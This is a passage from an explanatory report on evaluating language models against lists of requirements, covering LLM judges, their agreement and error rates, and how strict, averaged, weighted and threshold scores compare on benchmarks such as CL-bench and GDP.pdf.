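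The best model's original score of 23.7% is hard to interpret without a human baseline. Dou and colleagues describe context learning as something that "humans naturally possess", but a specialist working from the same manual might also miss one requirement in 17. If specialists passed 90% of tasks, the model's score would indicate a large gap in ability, but if they passed only 40%, much of the apparent gap would come from the lists of requirements.

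In a small study, two or three specialists who had no part in writing the benchmark could each attempt a few dozen tasks in their own field, and the builders could examine every requirement the specialists failed. Recruiting people would be easier for CL-bench Life, since most adults can follow a group chat or read a bank statement.

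## Judging each answer against its requirements

Even a well-written list of requirements gives a meaningful score only if the judge marks answers against it correctly. One run of CL-bench needs 31,607 marks, too many for people to make every time someone tests a model. The benchmarks and the ContextGuard study therefore all use a language model as the judge, though they set it up differently.

| | CL-bench | CL-bench Life | ContextGuard |
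|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
| Requirements per call | All | All | One |
| Votes per requirement | One | One | Three, and the majority decides |
| What the judge sees | Answer and requirements | Answer and requirements | Answer and one requirement |

The effort settings for GPT-5.1 are the defaults in the README for the benchmarks' code. Anyone running the code can change the judge. One modified copy used GPT-4o mini as the judge and added guidance on when different wordings count as equivalent. Two strict scores on "CL-bench" may come from different judges, so a reader should check before comparing them.

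### The whole list or one requirement at a time

Judges seem to be more accurate when they mark each requirement separately than when they mark the whole list at once. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges could tell whether answers followed instructions. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met requirements and its accuracy on unmet ones, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% with one requirement per call and 70.4% with the whole list. In both cases, the judges gave their reasons before each verdict, which by itself added about seven points to GPT-4.1's score.

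The size of the effect depends on the material. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 2,458 requirements. For research reports averaging 7,100 tokens, judging several requirements in one call made little difference. For records of coding sessions averaging 49,400 tokens, every judge tested did worse once a call held four or five requirements, often by more than ten points. CL-bench's answers are probably closer in length to the reports, but its lists have many more than five requirements, so neither result applies to it directly.

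The drawback is that taking three separate votes on every requirement requires 94,821 judge calls for one run of CL-bench, compared with 1,899 when the judge marks each list of requirements in one call.

### Judging without the context

*CL-bench Life* withholds the context and task from the judge because the judge failed to follow its instructions more often when it had them, and because they might bias its assessment. The judge prompts published in Dou and colleagues' paper and in *ContextGuard* have no field for the context either.

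Judging without the source documents works when a requirement contains the facts needed to check it, such as the correct gold totals for ten players. It works less well for prohibitions, such as the gallium task's bans on using numbers from outside the article and on revealing the system prompt. A judge that has neither the article nor the system prompt can only guess whether an unfamiliar number came from the article. It may also fail a correct answer that uses an unexpected method, because it can't check the data.

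A builder could give the judge the context only for requirements that refer to it. This would keep most calls short, though someone would have to label those requirements first.

### What the judge is told

CL-bench's prompt casts the judge as a rigorous teacher grading a student. It describes the grading as "strict, all-or-nothing." The judge then works through three steps:

1. List the explicit requirements, identify implicit ones such as language style or logical structure, and define how to check each.
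2. Check the answer against every requirement.
3. Review the marks for completeness, strictness, consistency and objectivity.

The judge model returns its reasons, a yes or no for each requirement, and an overall score of zero or one. CL-bench Life uses the same prompt.

Two parts of this prompt seem risky. Telling the judge to look for implicit requirements could lead it to add conditions that the experts didn't write. The prompt also explains how the marks will be combined, which the judge doesn't need. This might make it harsher, or less likely to fail a good answer over a detail. Dou and colleagues don't report comparing this prompt with a more neutral one.

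*ContextGuard* avoids both problems with a prompt that contains a single requirement, requires a brief reason, and allows a "yes" only if the answer clearly meets the requirement.

The effect of strict wording is hard to predict. Peng and colleagues tried a prompt that told the judge to accept an answer only if it met the requirement explicitly and completely. On the coding records, this prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2 points. A builder therefore has to test a prompt with the judge that will use it.

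### Agreement and chance

Dou and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen-3-Max mark answers, and each agreed with GPT-5.1 more than 90% of the time. But two judges will often agree by chance when most answers fail.

Suppose two judges each pass 15% of answers, picked at random. They both pass the same answer 2.25% of the time (0.15 × 0.15) and both fail it 72.25% of the time (0.85 × 0.85), so they agree on about 75% of answers by chance.

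Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If the two judges above agreed on 93% of answers, kappa would be (0.93 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.73.

*CL-bench Life* reports both measures. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded the answers of five models. Agreement between pairs of judges, including GPT-5.1, ranged from 93.0% to 94.5%, and kappa from 0.710 to 0.773. These figures are consistent with each judge passing about 14% of what it marks. That is close to the benchmark's average strict score of 13.8%, so the comparison was probably of verdicts on whole answers.

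If so, the judges disagree about a large share of the passing answers. When two judges each pass 14% of answers and disagree on 7%, each passes 3.5% that the other fails, which is a quarter of the answers it passes.

For CL-bench, Dou and colleagues don't give kappa or say whether they compared whole answers or single requirements. They conclude from the 90% agreement that GPT-5.1 doesn't noticeably favor its own answers, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether the disagreements tend to favor GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 leads Claude Opus 4.5 by only 2.6 points on the benchmark, and disagreement on up to 10% of answers could hide a bias that large. A better test would be whether GPT-5.1's lead shrinks when another model is the judge.

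### Checks by people

For both benchmarks, people also checked the judge's work on 100 answers, and the reported accuracy was above 90%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because CL-bench's annotators saw GPT-5.1's reasons and marks before deciding whether it was right, which probably made them more likely to agree. The models' average strict score is also only 17.2%, so a judge that failed every answer would be right about 83% of the time. At that rate, the sample would contain only about 17 passing answers, too few to show how often the judge wrongly fails a good one.

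Studies of other benchmarks give a better idea of how accurate judges are. For *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specification tasks, two people independently marked 852 requirements. They agreed on 89.6%, and a single language-model judgment agreed with a person on 89.9% on average. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model, agreed with people on 89.3% of 664 requirements, with a kappa of 0.76. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the best judges reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on coding records. The human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5%, respectively, against the final labels.

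So a good judge is about as reliable as a second person. But with an average of 16.6 requirements per answer, two people who disagree on one requirement in ten would often disagree on whether an answer meets them all, and so would a person and a judge.

Judges are much less accurate on hard cases. GPT-5.1, the judge for both benchmarks, had a balanced accuracy of only 72.3% on the hard part of RubricEval, which consists of requirements on which other judges had repeatedly disagreed. Such requirements are a small share of an ordinary list, but a single one can decide whether an answer passes under strict scoring.

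Asking a judge for more than a yes or no on each requirement doesn't seem to help. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that agreement between judges and people was about 20 points lower when there were three possible marks, including one for partial fulfillment. Some of that drop is expected because three options leave more room to disagree. The result still suggests that partial credit is more reliable when it is calculated from yes-or-no marks than when a judge decides how nearly an answer meets each requirement.

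### Too strict or too lenient

Peng and colleagues found two main kinds of error. Judges counted partly met requirements as fully met, and they added conditions that the requirements didn't contain. Some cases are close. For example, GPT-5.2's answer to the electron task implied the units of the position data without stating them, which a lenient judge might accept but a strict one would not.

Judges can be too strict or too lenient. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that three judges were systematically stricter than human experts. When the experts said an answer missed a requirement, the judges agreed 89–98% of the time, but they also marked requirements as missed that the experts considered met. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records and lenient on research reports.

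The choice of judge can greatly change a score. Pan and colleagues had three judges mark the same answers from one model, checking the whole list of requirements in one call without giving reasons. The share of requirements marked as met was 55% with GPT-5.1 as the judge and 80% with GPT-4o. When the judges checked one requirement per call and gave their reasons before the verdict, the range narrowed to 62–74%.

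Neither CL-bench nor CL-bench Life reports how often its judge wrongly fails a requirement and how often it wrongly passes one. The two rates have different effects on the strict score, so a single accuracy figure can't replace them.

### How consistent one judge is

*ContextGuard* measured how often its judge agreed with itself. Any two of its three votes matched on 88.29% of 62,308 requirement checks. When each vote was used to decide whether the whole answer passed, the verdicts matched for 93.46% of 3,720 answers. These figures don't measure accuracy, since a judge that always made the same mistake would score 100%.

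Agreement is higher for whole answers than for individual requirements because most answers fail several requirements, so changing one doubtful mark would still leave them failing overall. After correcting for chance, kappa is roughly 0.7 for both, so the verdicts on whole answers are not more dependable.

*ContextGuard* also reports that individual votes match the majority 94.14% of the time for requirements and 96.73% for answers. These figures repeat the information in the pairwise agreement rates, because with three yes-or-no votes, the rate of disagreement with the majority is always half the rate of disagreement between pairs. The requirements figure means that the votes split two to one on about 18% of requirements, or around three per answer. With a single vote, many strict scores would depend partly on luck. GPT-5.1 may be more consistent than this smaller judge, but neither benchmark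 reports a similar test of it.

### How judging errors build up

A judge's errors compound over a list in the same way as a model's. If the judge has an independent chance *e* of wrongly failing each requirement, an answer that meets all *n* requirements passes with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With 16.6 requirements, a perfect answer passes about 85% of the time when *e* is 1%, 72% when it is 2%, and 43% when it is 5%. On CL-bench's longest list, which has 114 requirements, a perfect answer would pass about 10% of the time when *e* is 2%.

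In practice, the judge's errors probably cluster on ambiguous requirements, which makes their effect smaller. Even so, no model could score close to 100% with such a judge, however well it learned from the context.

When the judge wrongly passes unmet requirements, it raises the strict score. These errors matter most for answers that fail only one requirement, because a single error turns them into passes. An answer that fails three requirements passes only if the judge gets all three wrong. If the judge wrongly passes 10% of unmet requirements and its errors are independent, that happens one time in a thousand.

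The table below shows both effects for an imaginary model that meets 75% of requirements overall. The model meets every requirement on 10% of tasks and misses exactly one on 13%, roughly the proportions that *ContextGuard* reports for Qwen3.5-4B. The table leaves out answers that pass by mistake despite two or more real failures, since they would add little.

| Judge's errors | Strict score | Requirement average |
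|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 75.0% |
| Wrongly fails 2% of met requirements | 7.2% | 73.5% |
| Wrongly passes 10% of unmet requirements | 11.3% | 77.5% |
| Both | 8.1% | 76.0% |

With both kinds of error, the strict score falls by about a fifth of its value, while the requirement average barely changes. One wrong mark changes an answer's average by only about six points, but it can flip the strict result between pass and fail. Opposite errors also cancel out in the average, whereas under strict scoring a wrongly failed requirement makes a perfect answer fail even if the judge is too generous elsewhere.

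The judge also affects the average. In the third row, the average changes by more points than the strict score, but by a much smaller proportion. A judge that is lenient about everything can raise the average a lot, as the range from 55% to 80% in Pan and colleagues' test shows.

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* that conservative rules for comparing essays tended to lower agreement between language-model judges and people. Under one such rule, an essay counted as better than another only if it scored at least as well on every criterion and higher on at least one.

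### Making the marks more reliable

**Taking several votes reduces judging errors.** If each vote has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a requirement, the majority of three votes will wrongly fail it only 0.7% of the time. A perfect answer to an average task would then pass about 89% of the time instead of 43%. Peng and colleagues found that three to five votes give most of the benefit. Extra votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time, so the real gain will be smaller than calculated here.

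**A second judge from another developer** can catch many errors that repeated votes by the first would miss. Peng and colleagues compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that they overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. Requiring both judges to pass a requirement would produce more wrong failures, and requiring only one would produce more wrong passes, so it is better to have a person settle disagreements. Pan and colleagues tested four judges on 506 difficult cases. When all four agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time, but when they disagreed, a majority vote was right only 69.5% of the time.

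Disagreement between judges can also point to an unclear requirement, but rewriting the requirement until they agree may not make them more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) used five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, to find the most disputed parts of the scoring instructions for three benchmarks, then had a language model clarify those parts. On a benchmark of news summaries, the judges agreed with one another more afterward, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On the other two benchmarks, neither kind of agreement improved meaningfully.

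**People should review answers that fail only one requirement.** Catching errors that change the strict score takes little work here, because the reviewer has to check only the failed requirement. Reviewing only these answers can only raise the score, so reviewers should also check a sample of passing answers, starting with the requirements on which the votes or judges split. Reviewers should have the context and make their own decision before they see the judge's. The evaluator can then publish how many requirements the judge wrongly failed and how many it wrongly passed.

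## Turning many judgements into one score

Once the judge has marked every answer, the evaluator has to decide how much credit an answer should lose for an unmet requirement. It can lose all the credit for the task, an equal share of it, or a share that depends on how much the requirement matters. This choice can reverse the ranking of two answers even when nobody disputes the marks.

### The formulas

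Suppose a task has *m* requirements. The mark z₁ is 1 if the answer meets the first requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and so on up to zₘ. Each rule turns these marks into a score for the task.

| Rule | Score for one task |
|---|---|
| Strict | z₁ × z₂ × … × zₘ |
| Requirement average | (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ) / m |
| Threshold | 1 if the requirement average is at least *t*, otherwise 0 |
| Weighted | (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ) |
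| Essential requirements | The product of the marks for the essential requirements only |

The evaluator chooses the fraction *t* for the threshold score, and someone assigns each requirement a number of points, *w*, for the weighted score. A benchmark's overall score is usually the mean of its task scores, and *ContextGuard* writes CL-bench's strict score as such a mean.

A hypothetical longer version of the drone task, with ten requirements, shows how the rules differ. Two requirements, refusing the launch override and including the airspace request, are essential and worth six points each. The other eight concern layout and wording, such as citing the manual's section numbers, and are worth one point each. Answer A misses only the airspace request, answer B misses three minor requirements, and answer C misses five minor requirements.

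| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Requirement average | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Threshold of 60% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Threshold of 80% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted | 70% | 85% | 75% |
| Essential requirements | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Answer A has the highest requirement average but the lowest weighted score. It is the only answer that passes an 80% threshold and the only one that fails the essential rule. The strict rule gives all three answers the same score. A perfect answer would get full marks under every rule, so scores can differ between rules only when an answer is imperfect. On CL-bench, the large majority of answers are imperfect, even for the best models.

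The weighted ranking depends on how many points the two essential requirements are worth. If they were worth less than three points each, answer A would still come first. Between three and five points, it would come second, and above five it would come last. Neither the manual nor the operator's message establishes which weight is right.

The essential rule gives B and C the same score, although B meets two more requirements. An evaluator who wants to keep that difference can multiply the essential score by the requirement average, which gives 0%, 70% and 50%.

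### Pooling or averaging by task

The requirement average has two versions. The pooled version divides the number of requirements met across the whole benchmark by the total number of requirements, so tasks with more requirements count for more. The other version calculates the fraction of requirements met in each task and then averages those fractions, so every task counts equally.

Suppose a model meets two of the real drone task's four requirements and 19 of the 20 on another task's list. Pooling all the requirements gives a score of 21/24, or 87.5%, while averaging the two tasks' scores of 50% and 95% gives 72.5%. Pooling gives longer lists more weight, so CL-bench's longest list, with 114 requirements, counts more than 28 lists of four combined.

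Papers use similar names for both versions. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models follow the long instructions that developers write for AI agents. It pools the requirements and calls the result CSR, for "constraint success rate". *ScopeIF* (2026) uses the same name for an average by task. *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, also averages by task and abbreviates its measure to CSR.

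Conditional requirements, such as those that apply only if the answer mentions a certain item, raise a similar problem. Qi and colleagues leave such a requirement out of the count when it doesn't apply, whereas Garre and colleagues, in *GDP.xlsx*, count it as met. If four of a task's ten requirements don't apply and an answer meets three of the other six, its average is 50% by the first method and 70% by the second. The strict score is the same either way, because an answer passes if it meets every requirement that applies.

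### How other benchmarks score answers

Researchers have reported both a strict score and a requirement average since at least 2023. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. GPT-4 followed 83.57% of the instructions and followed every instruction in 76.89% of the prompts. The figures for PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, were 55.76% and 43.07%.

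IFEval uses the word "strict" in a different sense. Its strict accuracy counts only answers that pass exactly as the model wrote them, while its loose accuracy also counts answers that pass after small changes, such as removing asterisks or an opening line like "Sure, here it is". IFEval reports both for whole prompts and for single instructions. GPT-4's 83.57% is therefore "strict" in IFEval's sense, although it is a requirement average.

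The gap grew as the lists of requirements got longer. *AGENTIF* averages 11.9 requirements per task, compared with about 1.5 for IFEval. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest requirement average, 59.8%, and a strict score of 26.9%. QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, came fourth on the requirement average with 58.1% but first on the strict score with 27.2%.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports only a strict score. GPT-5 scored 77.9% on lists that average between six and ten requirements, depending on the category. The category with the shortest lists wasn't the easiest. GPT-5 passed 86.9% of single-turn prompts, which average 7.4 requirements, but only 73.9% of prompts that depend on instructions from earlier in a conversation, which average 6.1.

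In OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, physicians weighted each requirement from −10 to 10 points, with negative points for things a good answer shouldn't do. The score for a conversation is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. An answer can make up for an omission by doing other things well, and a harmful statement can cancel out good advice elsewhere.

Several recent benchmarks of professional work rank models by the strict score instead. Garre, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *GDP.pdf*, had professionals write 100 questions about documents such as leases, insurance policies and floor plans. They rank models by the strict score and use the requirement average, calculated by task, to analyze strengths and weaknesses. Surge AI, the company behind the benchmark, has published both scores for 11 models, including these seven:

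| Model | Strict score | Requirement average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25% | 76.76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23% | 76.94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 76.24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17% | 73.07% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 64.83% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2% | 50.98% |
| Nova 2 Pro | 2% | 40.03% |

The top three models are within one point of each other on the requirement average but four points apart on the strict score. Four points is only four questions out of 100, so the gap isn't strong evidence that one of them is better. At the bottom, Mistral Large 3 and Nova 2 Pro have the same strict score, but their requirement averages differ by 11 points.

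Developers don't always report the same type of score. According to Surge AI, OpenAI reported a *GDP.pdf* score of 30.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the strict score. Anthropic, in its July 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5, reported 83.4%, which is the requirement average. Anthropic stated which measure it used, but someone who saw only the two numbers might think one model was almost three times as good as the other. Anthropic also used its own software and a different judge, so even its requirement average isn't directly comparable with those in the table.

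Anthropic reported both scores for another benchmark, the Legal Agent Benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey. It tests models on the kind of work a law firm's partner might give an associate, and its tasks have a median of 56 requirements each. Claude Opus 5 met 93.74% of requirements and passed 23.58% of tasks. On a separate set of tasks that Harvey keeps private, it met 94.1% of requirements and passed 11.7% of tasks.

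Harvey ran the second test itself, so differences in set-up may explain part of the drop. But the result shows that strict scores can differ widely even when requirement averages are nearly identical.

### Why a high average can go with a low strict score

The requirement average sets only loose limits on the strict score. If every task has *m* requirements and a model meets a share *a* of them, the strict score is highest, at *a*, when each answer meets either all its requirements or none. It is lowest when each failing answer misses just one requirement, because the failures are then spread across as many tasks as possible. The score is then 1 − m(1 − a), or zero if that is negative. With CL-bench's average of 16.6 requirements per task, a model that meets 95% of them could have a strict score anywhere from 17% to 95%.

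If failures are independent and a model has a chance *p* of meeting each requirement, its strict score is pᵐ, which lies between these limits. For 16.6 requirements, this gives:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Strict score |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 95% | 43% |
| 98% | 72% |
| 99% | 85% |

Such a model would have to meet about 96% of the requirements to solve half of the tasks, and 99.4% to solve 90% of the tasks.

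On CL-bench, GPT-5.1 solved far more tasks than this formula predicts, as noted earlier. *ContextGuard* makes it possible to repeat the comparison for the small model Qwen3.5-4B. The paper doesn't give the model's requirement average, but one can work it out from what happened when the model revised its answers. The revision fixed 34.3% of the requirements that the first answers had failed, and broke 9.3% of those they had met. Overall, the share of requirements met rose by 1.86 percentage points. If *u* is the share that the first answers failed, then:

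0.343u − 0.093(1 − u) = 0.0186

The solution is u = 0.256, so the first answers met about 74.4% of requirements. In the paper, the revision changed the verdict on 15.7% of all requirements, and solving 0.343u + 0.093(1 − u) = 0.157 also gives u = 0.256.

If failures were independent, a model that meets 74.4% of requirements would pass 0.744¹⁶·⁶ of tasks, or about 0.7%. Qwen3.5-4B passed 9.64%, about 13 times as many. The other benchmarks that report both scores allow the same comparison.

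| Benchmark and model | Requirements per task | Requirement average | Strict score if failures were independent | Actual strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, PaLM 2 S | 1.5 | 55.76% | 42% | 43.07% |
| IFEval, GPT-4 | 1.5 | 83.57% | 76% | 76.89% |
| *AGENTIF*, o1-mini | 11.9 | 59.8% | 0.2% | 26.9% |
| CL-bench, Qwen3.5-4B | 16.6 | 74.4% | 0.7% | 9.64% |
| Legal Agent Benchmark, Claude Opus 5 | 56 (median) | 93.74% | 2.7% | 23.58% |

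The prediction is close for IFEval, but many of its prompts have only one instruction, so the two scores can't differ much. The prediction is far too low for the benchmarks with long lists. The figure for *AGENTIF* exaggerates the error somewhat, because the 11.9 includes conditional requirements that often don't apply.

One reason for the error is that the number of requirements varies between tasks. A model with an independent 74.4% chance of meeting each requirement would pass 31% of tasks with four requirements and almost none with 30. Tasks with few requirements raise the overall strict score by more than tasks with many lower it. For example, if the number of requirements were spread evenly between 5 and 28, the prediction would rise from 0.7% to 3.7%. CL-bench's real spread is wider, so this variation could account for a good part of the error.

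List length probably affects the pass rate less than it would if requirements were met independently. Procedural tasks average 20.1 requirements and empirical tasks 13.7, so under independence Qwen3.5-4B should pass empirical tasks at nearly seven times the rate. It passed 9.55% of empirical tasks and 9.13% of procedural ones. The model might be better at meeting each procedural requirement, which would hide some of the effect of length, but the pass rates are remarkably close for lists of such different lengths.

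The other reason is that failures cluster. A model that misreads the central rule of an invented game, for example, will fail every requirement that depends on that rule.

A small amount of clustering is enough to produce the observed scores. For example, a model might meet 98% of the requirements on an easy 13% of tasks, but only 71% on the rest. If every list had 16.6 requirements, its requirement average would be 74.5% and its strict score 9.6%, almost exactly the figures for Qwen3.5-4B. Nearly all of its passes would come from the easy tasks. Other mixtures would fit equally well, so this example doesn't show how Qwen3.5-4B's failures were spread.

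Missing answers also add a little clustering, because *ContextGuard* counts them as failing every requirement. Two complete runs would contain 63,214 requirements, and the judge marked 62,308, so only about 1.4% belonged to missing answers.

Because failures cluster, a developer who knows only that a model meets 74% of requirements can't tell whether it solves 1% of tasks or 10%. The formula for independent failures is likely to give an answer that is far too low.

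### Steady progress that looks sudden

Under strict scoring, equal improvements in a model can change the score by very different amounts. In the calculation for independent failures, raising the chance of meeting each requirement from 70% to 80% adds about two points to the strict score, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 15. A developer who followed only the strict score would see almost no progress for a long time, then a rapid rise.

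Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made this argument about language models in general in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Other researchers had reported that some abilities were absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the abruptness often came from how performance was measured. For example, a model must get every digit right to get a sum right, so its accuracy is roughly the chance of getting one digit right raised to the power of the number of digits. When they scored arithmetic answers from GPT-3 family models by how many edits each answer needed, the improvement was gradual rather than sudden.

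There have been two main kinds of reply. Jason Wei, who led an influential 2022 paper on these abilities, answered that people often want an exact answer. Someone who asks for a sum has little use for one that is nearly right, so a jump in accuracy is a real change in what the model is good for. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that on some tasks the jumps remained under smoother measures that gave partial credit. Performance on these tasks stayed at the level of guessing until the model's error in predicting its training text fell below a certain point, and then it rose. Schaeffer and colleagues hadn't ruled this out, since their claim was about the jumps that others had reported, and they accepted that some abilities might really appear suddenly.

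The *GDP.pdf* scores show the effect that Schaeffer and colleagues describe, though across models rather than over time. From Nova 2 Pro to Mistral Large 3, the requirement average rises by 11 points but the strict score doesn't change. From Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-5.5, the average rises by 12 points and the strict score by 15.

On CL-bench the effect is probably weaker than the calculation suggests, because failures cluster in the same tasks. Qwen3.5-4B solves almost a tenth of the tasks, whereas a model with the same requirement average would solve almost none if failures were independent. The strict score therefore starts rising earlier and has a smaller jump left to make. If a model's strict score jumped from 25% to 60%, its users would notice, since many more of its answers would be complete. But an evaluator would have to check whether the requirement average had also jumped before concluding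 that the model had acquired a new ability to learn from context.

### The case for each rule

The strict score suits work where the whole answer must be right. Garre, Ritchie and colleagues argue that most benchmarks measure how hard a task a model can manage, while a company that wants to automate its document work needs to know what the model will get right every time. They chose questions that at least two leading models had failed, so the models' scores are lower than they would be on ordinary documents, but this doesn't affect the argument.

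Strict scoring also makes sense when requirements work only in combination. In 39 of the 70 tasks in *GDP.xlsx*, one requirement is that the answer must include every item in a set, and another is that it must include nothing else. A model asked which tenancies will have a rent change could meet the first requirement by listing every tenancy in the workbook. That answer would be useless, but it would still earn partial credit, whereas strict scoring would fail it.

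Thomas Nolan and Donald Berwick made a similar case for health care in *All-or-None Measurement Raises the Bar on Performance* (2006). Hospitals often reported how frequently they carried out each recommended step of a treatment. Nolan and Berwick wanted them to report the share of patients who received every step. If a hospital carries out each of five steps for 90% of patients, the share who receive all five could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. They argued that patients care about getting all of their treatment, that an all-or-none measure encourages staff to improve the whole process, and that it leaves more room to show improvement when the figures for separate steps are already high.

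The last of these points holds for language models only at the top of the scale. If failures are independent, raising the share of requirements met from 95% to 96% adds about eight points to CL-bench's strict score, while raising it from 70% to 71% adds less than a tenth of a point. The parallel with health care is also imperfect, because a set of treatment steps usually has only a few items, each with evidence that it helps patients. CL-bench's lists are much longer and include requirements that do little harm when missed, such as stating the units in the electron task.

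The requirement average is better than the strict score for showing what a model can and can't do. Every mark affects it, so it can distinguish two weak models that both solve almost nothing, and it can show improvement before the strict score changes. Garre, Ritchie and colleagues use it to compare performance on different kinds of document for this reason. It also limits the harm from a badly written requirement. Its main weaknesses are that it weights all requirements equally and gives credit for things a model could do without the context.

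A threshold score is easy to understand, but there is rarely a good reason to choose one cutoff over another. In the invented example, a threshold of 80% passes only the answer that nobody could legally fly. *CL-bench Life* avoids choosing a cutoff by publishing the score at every threshold.

Weights are a natural solution when some requirements matter more than others and the damage from missing them adds up. They work less well when one omission ruins the answer. Answer A in the example leaves out the airspace request but still refuses the override. However many points the two essential requirements are worth, A gets at least half the total.

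An essential rule handles this case, and the commercial evaluator Artificial Analysis already uses something like it. According to its *GDP.pdf Benchmark* page, the company's version of Harvey's legal benchmark gives no credit to an answer that contains a serious fabrication, even if the answer meets every requirement. This adds an essential requirement to a strict rule. A more forgiving test could use a requirement average but give partial credit only to answers that meet the essential requirements.

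Someone still has to decide what is essential, and this can be difficult even for a single question. One *GDP.pdf* task asks which subtypes of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a group of connective tissue disorders, are linked to mutations in a certain gene, according to a research review. Gemini 3.5 Flash met 10 of the 11 requirements. It named the right subtype and described its features correctly, but it broke the eleventh requirement by listing a related genetic syndrome as a separate subtype. Its requirement average was 90.9%, but it failed under the strict rule. The question asked for the subtypes, so the model's list was wrong, though a doctor who already knew the field might consider this a minor error of classification.

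CL-bench doesn't mark any of its requirements as essential. Its lists are public, though, so a panel of specialists could label the essential ones, perhaps by Lawshe's voting method.

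## Reading answers that almost pass

The scoring rules differ most on answers that miss only a few requirements. No score shows whether the missed requirements matter, so someone has to check which ones they were.

### Thirty minutes in a flood

One CL-bench task in the appendix of *ContextGuard* puts the model in charge of an invented flood-response system. Other software agents report on water levels, the power grid, public mood and emergency crews. The model has to issue one set of orders for the next 30 minutes, with the operational commands in JSON. The system prompt sets firm rules. For example, the model must order an evacuation if the flood level is critical and there is a panic alert, and it must not send commands to pumps or other infrastructure while the grid is overloaded.

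The task has 33 requirements, and the appendix gives results for four answers by Qwen3.5-4B.

| Answer | Requirements failed | Requirement average | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 6 | 82% | 0 |
| Draft written with a reminder of the instructions | 3 | 91% | 0 |
| Revision with a list of things to fix | 1 | 97% | 0 |
| Revision with lists of things to fix and things to keep | 0 | 100% | 1 |

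The model wrote the second draft separately from the first, and both revisions start from the second draft, so the four answers aren't successive improvements on a single answer.

The first draft ignored a report from at least one of the other agents, and it didn't send its commands to the right teams or systems. Either failure could be disastrous in a real flood. For example, crews can't carry out an evacuation order they never receive. The second draft took account of all the reports and scored 91%, but it still failed the requirement about sending commands, which could have left people in a flooding district.

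The answer that scored 97% failed only the requirement to use map and impact data when choosing targets or judging severity. Crews need to know where to go, and in the lines that *ContextGuard* prints, this answer already names the affected zone and includes a request for a map of evacuation routes. The clearest change in the passing answer is that each instruction cites the report behind it, including the map data. A crew would probably have done much the same with either answer.

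The improvement from 91% to 97% therefore seems to matter more than the one from 97% to 100%, but only the second improvement changes the strict score.

One of the second draft's three failures may also be a judging error. The judge failed it for not issuing infrastructure commands that were both necessary and allowed. The draft left them out because the grid was overloaded, and the rules forbid such commands during an overload. Without that failure, its average would be 94%.

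### How many answers come this close

*ContextGuard* also counts how many requirements Qwen3.5-4B's original answers failed on each of CL-bench's 1,899 tasks.

| Requirements failed | Tasks | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 183 | 9.6% |
| 1 | 243 | 12.8% |
| 2–3 | 567 | 29.9% |
| 4–8 | 700 | 36.9% |
| More than 8 | 206 | 10.8% |

A near miss is an answer that fails one, two or three requirements. Near misses make up 810 of the 1,716 failures, or 47.2%. The appendix gives this percentage, but the main text gives 48.3%.

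The main text probably leaves out 39 tasks for which the model produced no usable answer, since 810 is 48.3% of the remaining 1,677 failures. Two other figures fit this inference. Leaving out 39 answers would explain why the share of failures that miss no more than five requirements is 71.0% in the appendix and 72.6% in the main text. The check of the judge's consistency also covered 3,720 answers from two runs, which is 39 fewer per run than a complete run would contain. Missing answers count as failing every requirement, so as many as 39 of the 206 answers counted in the last row may be missing answers.

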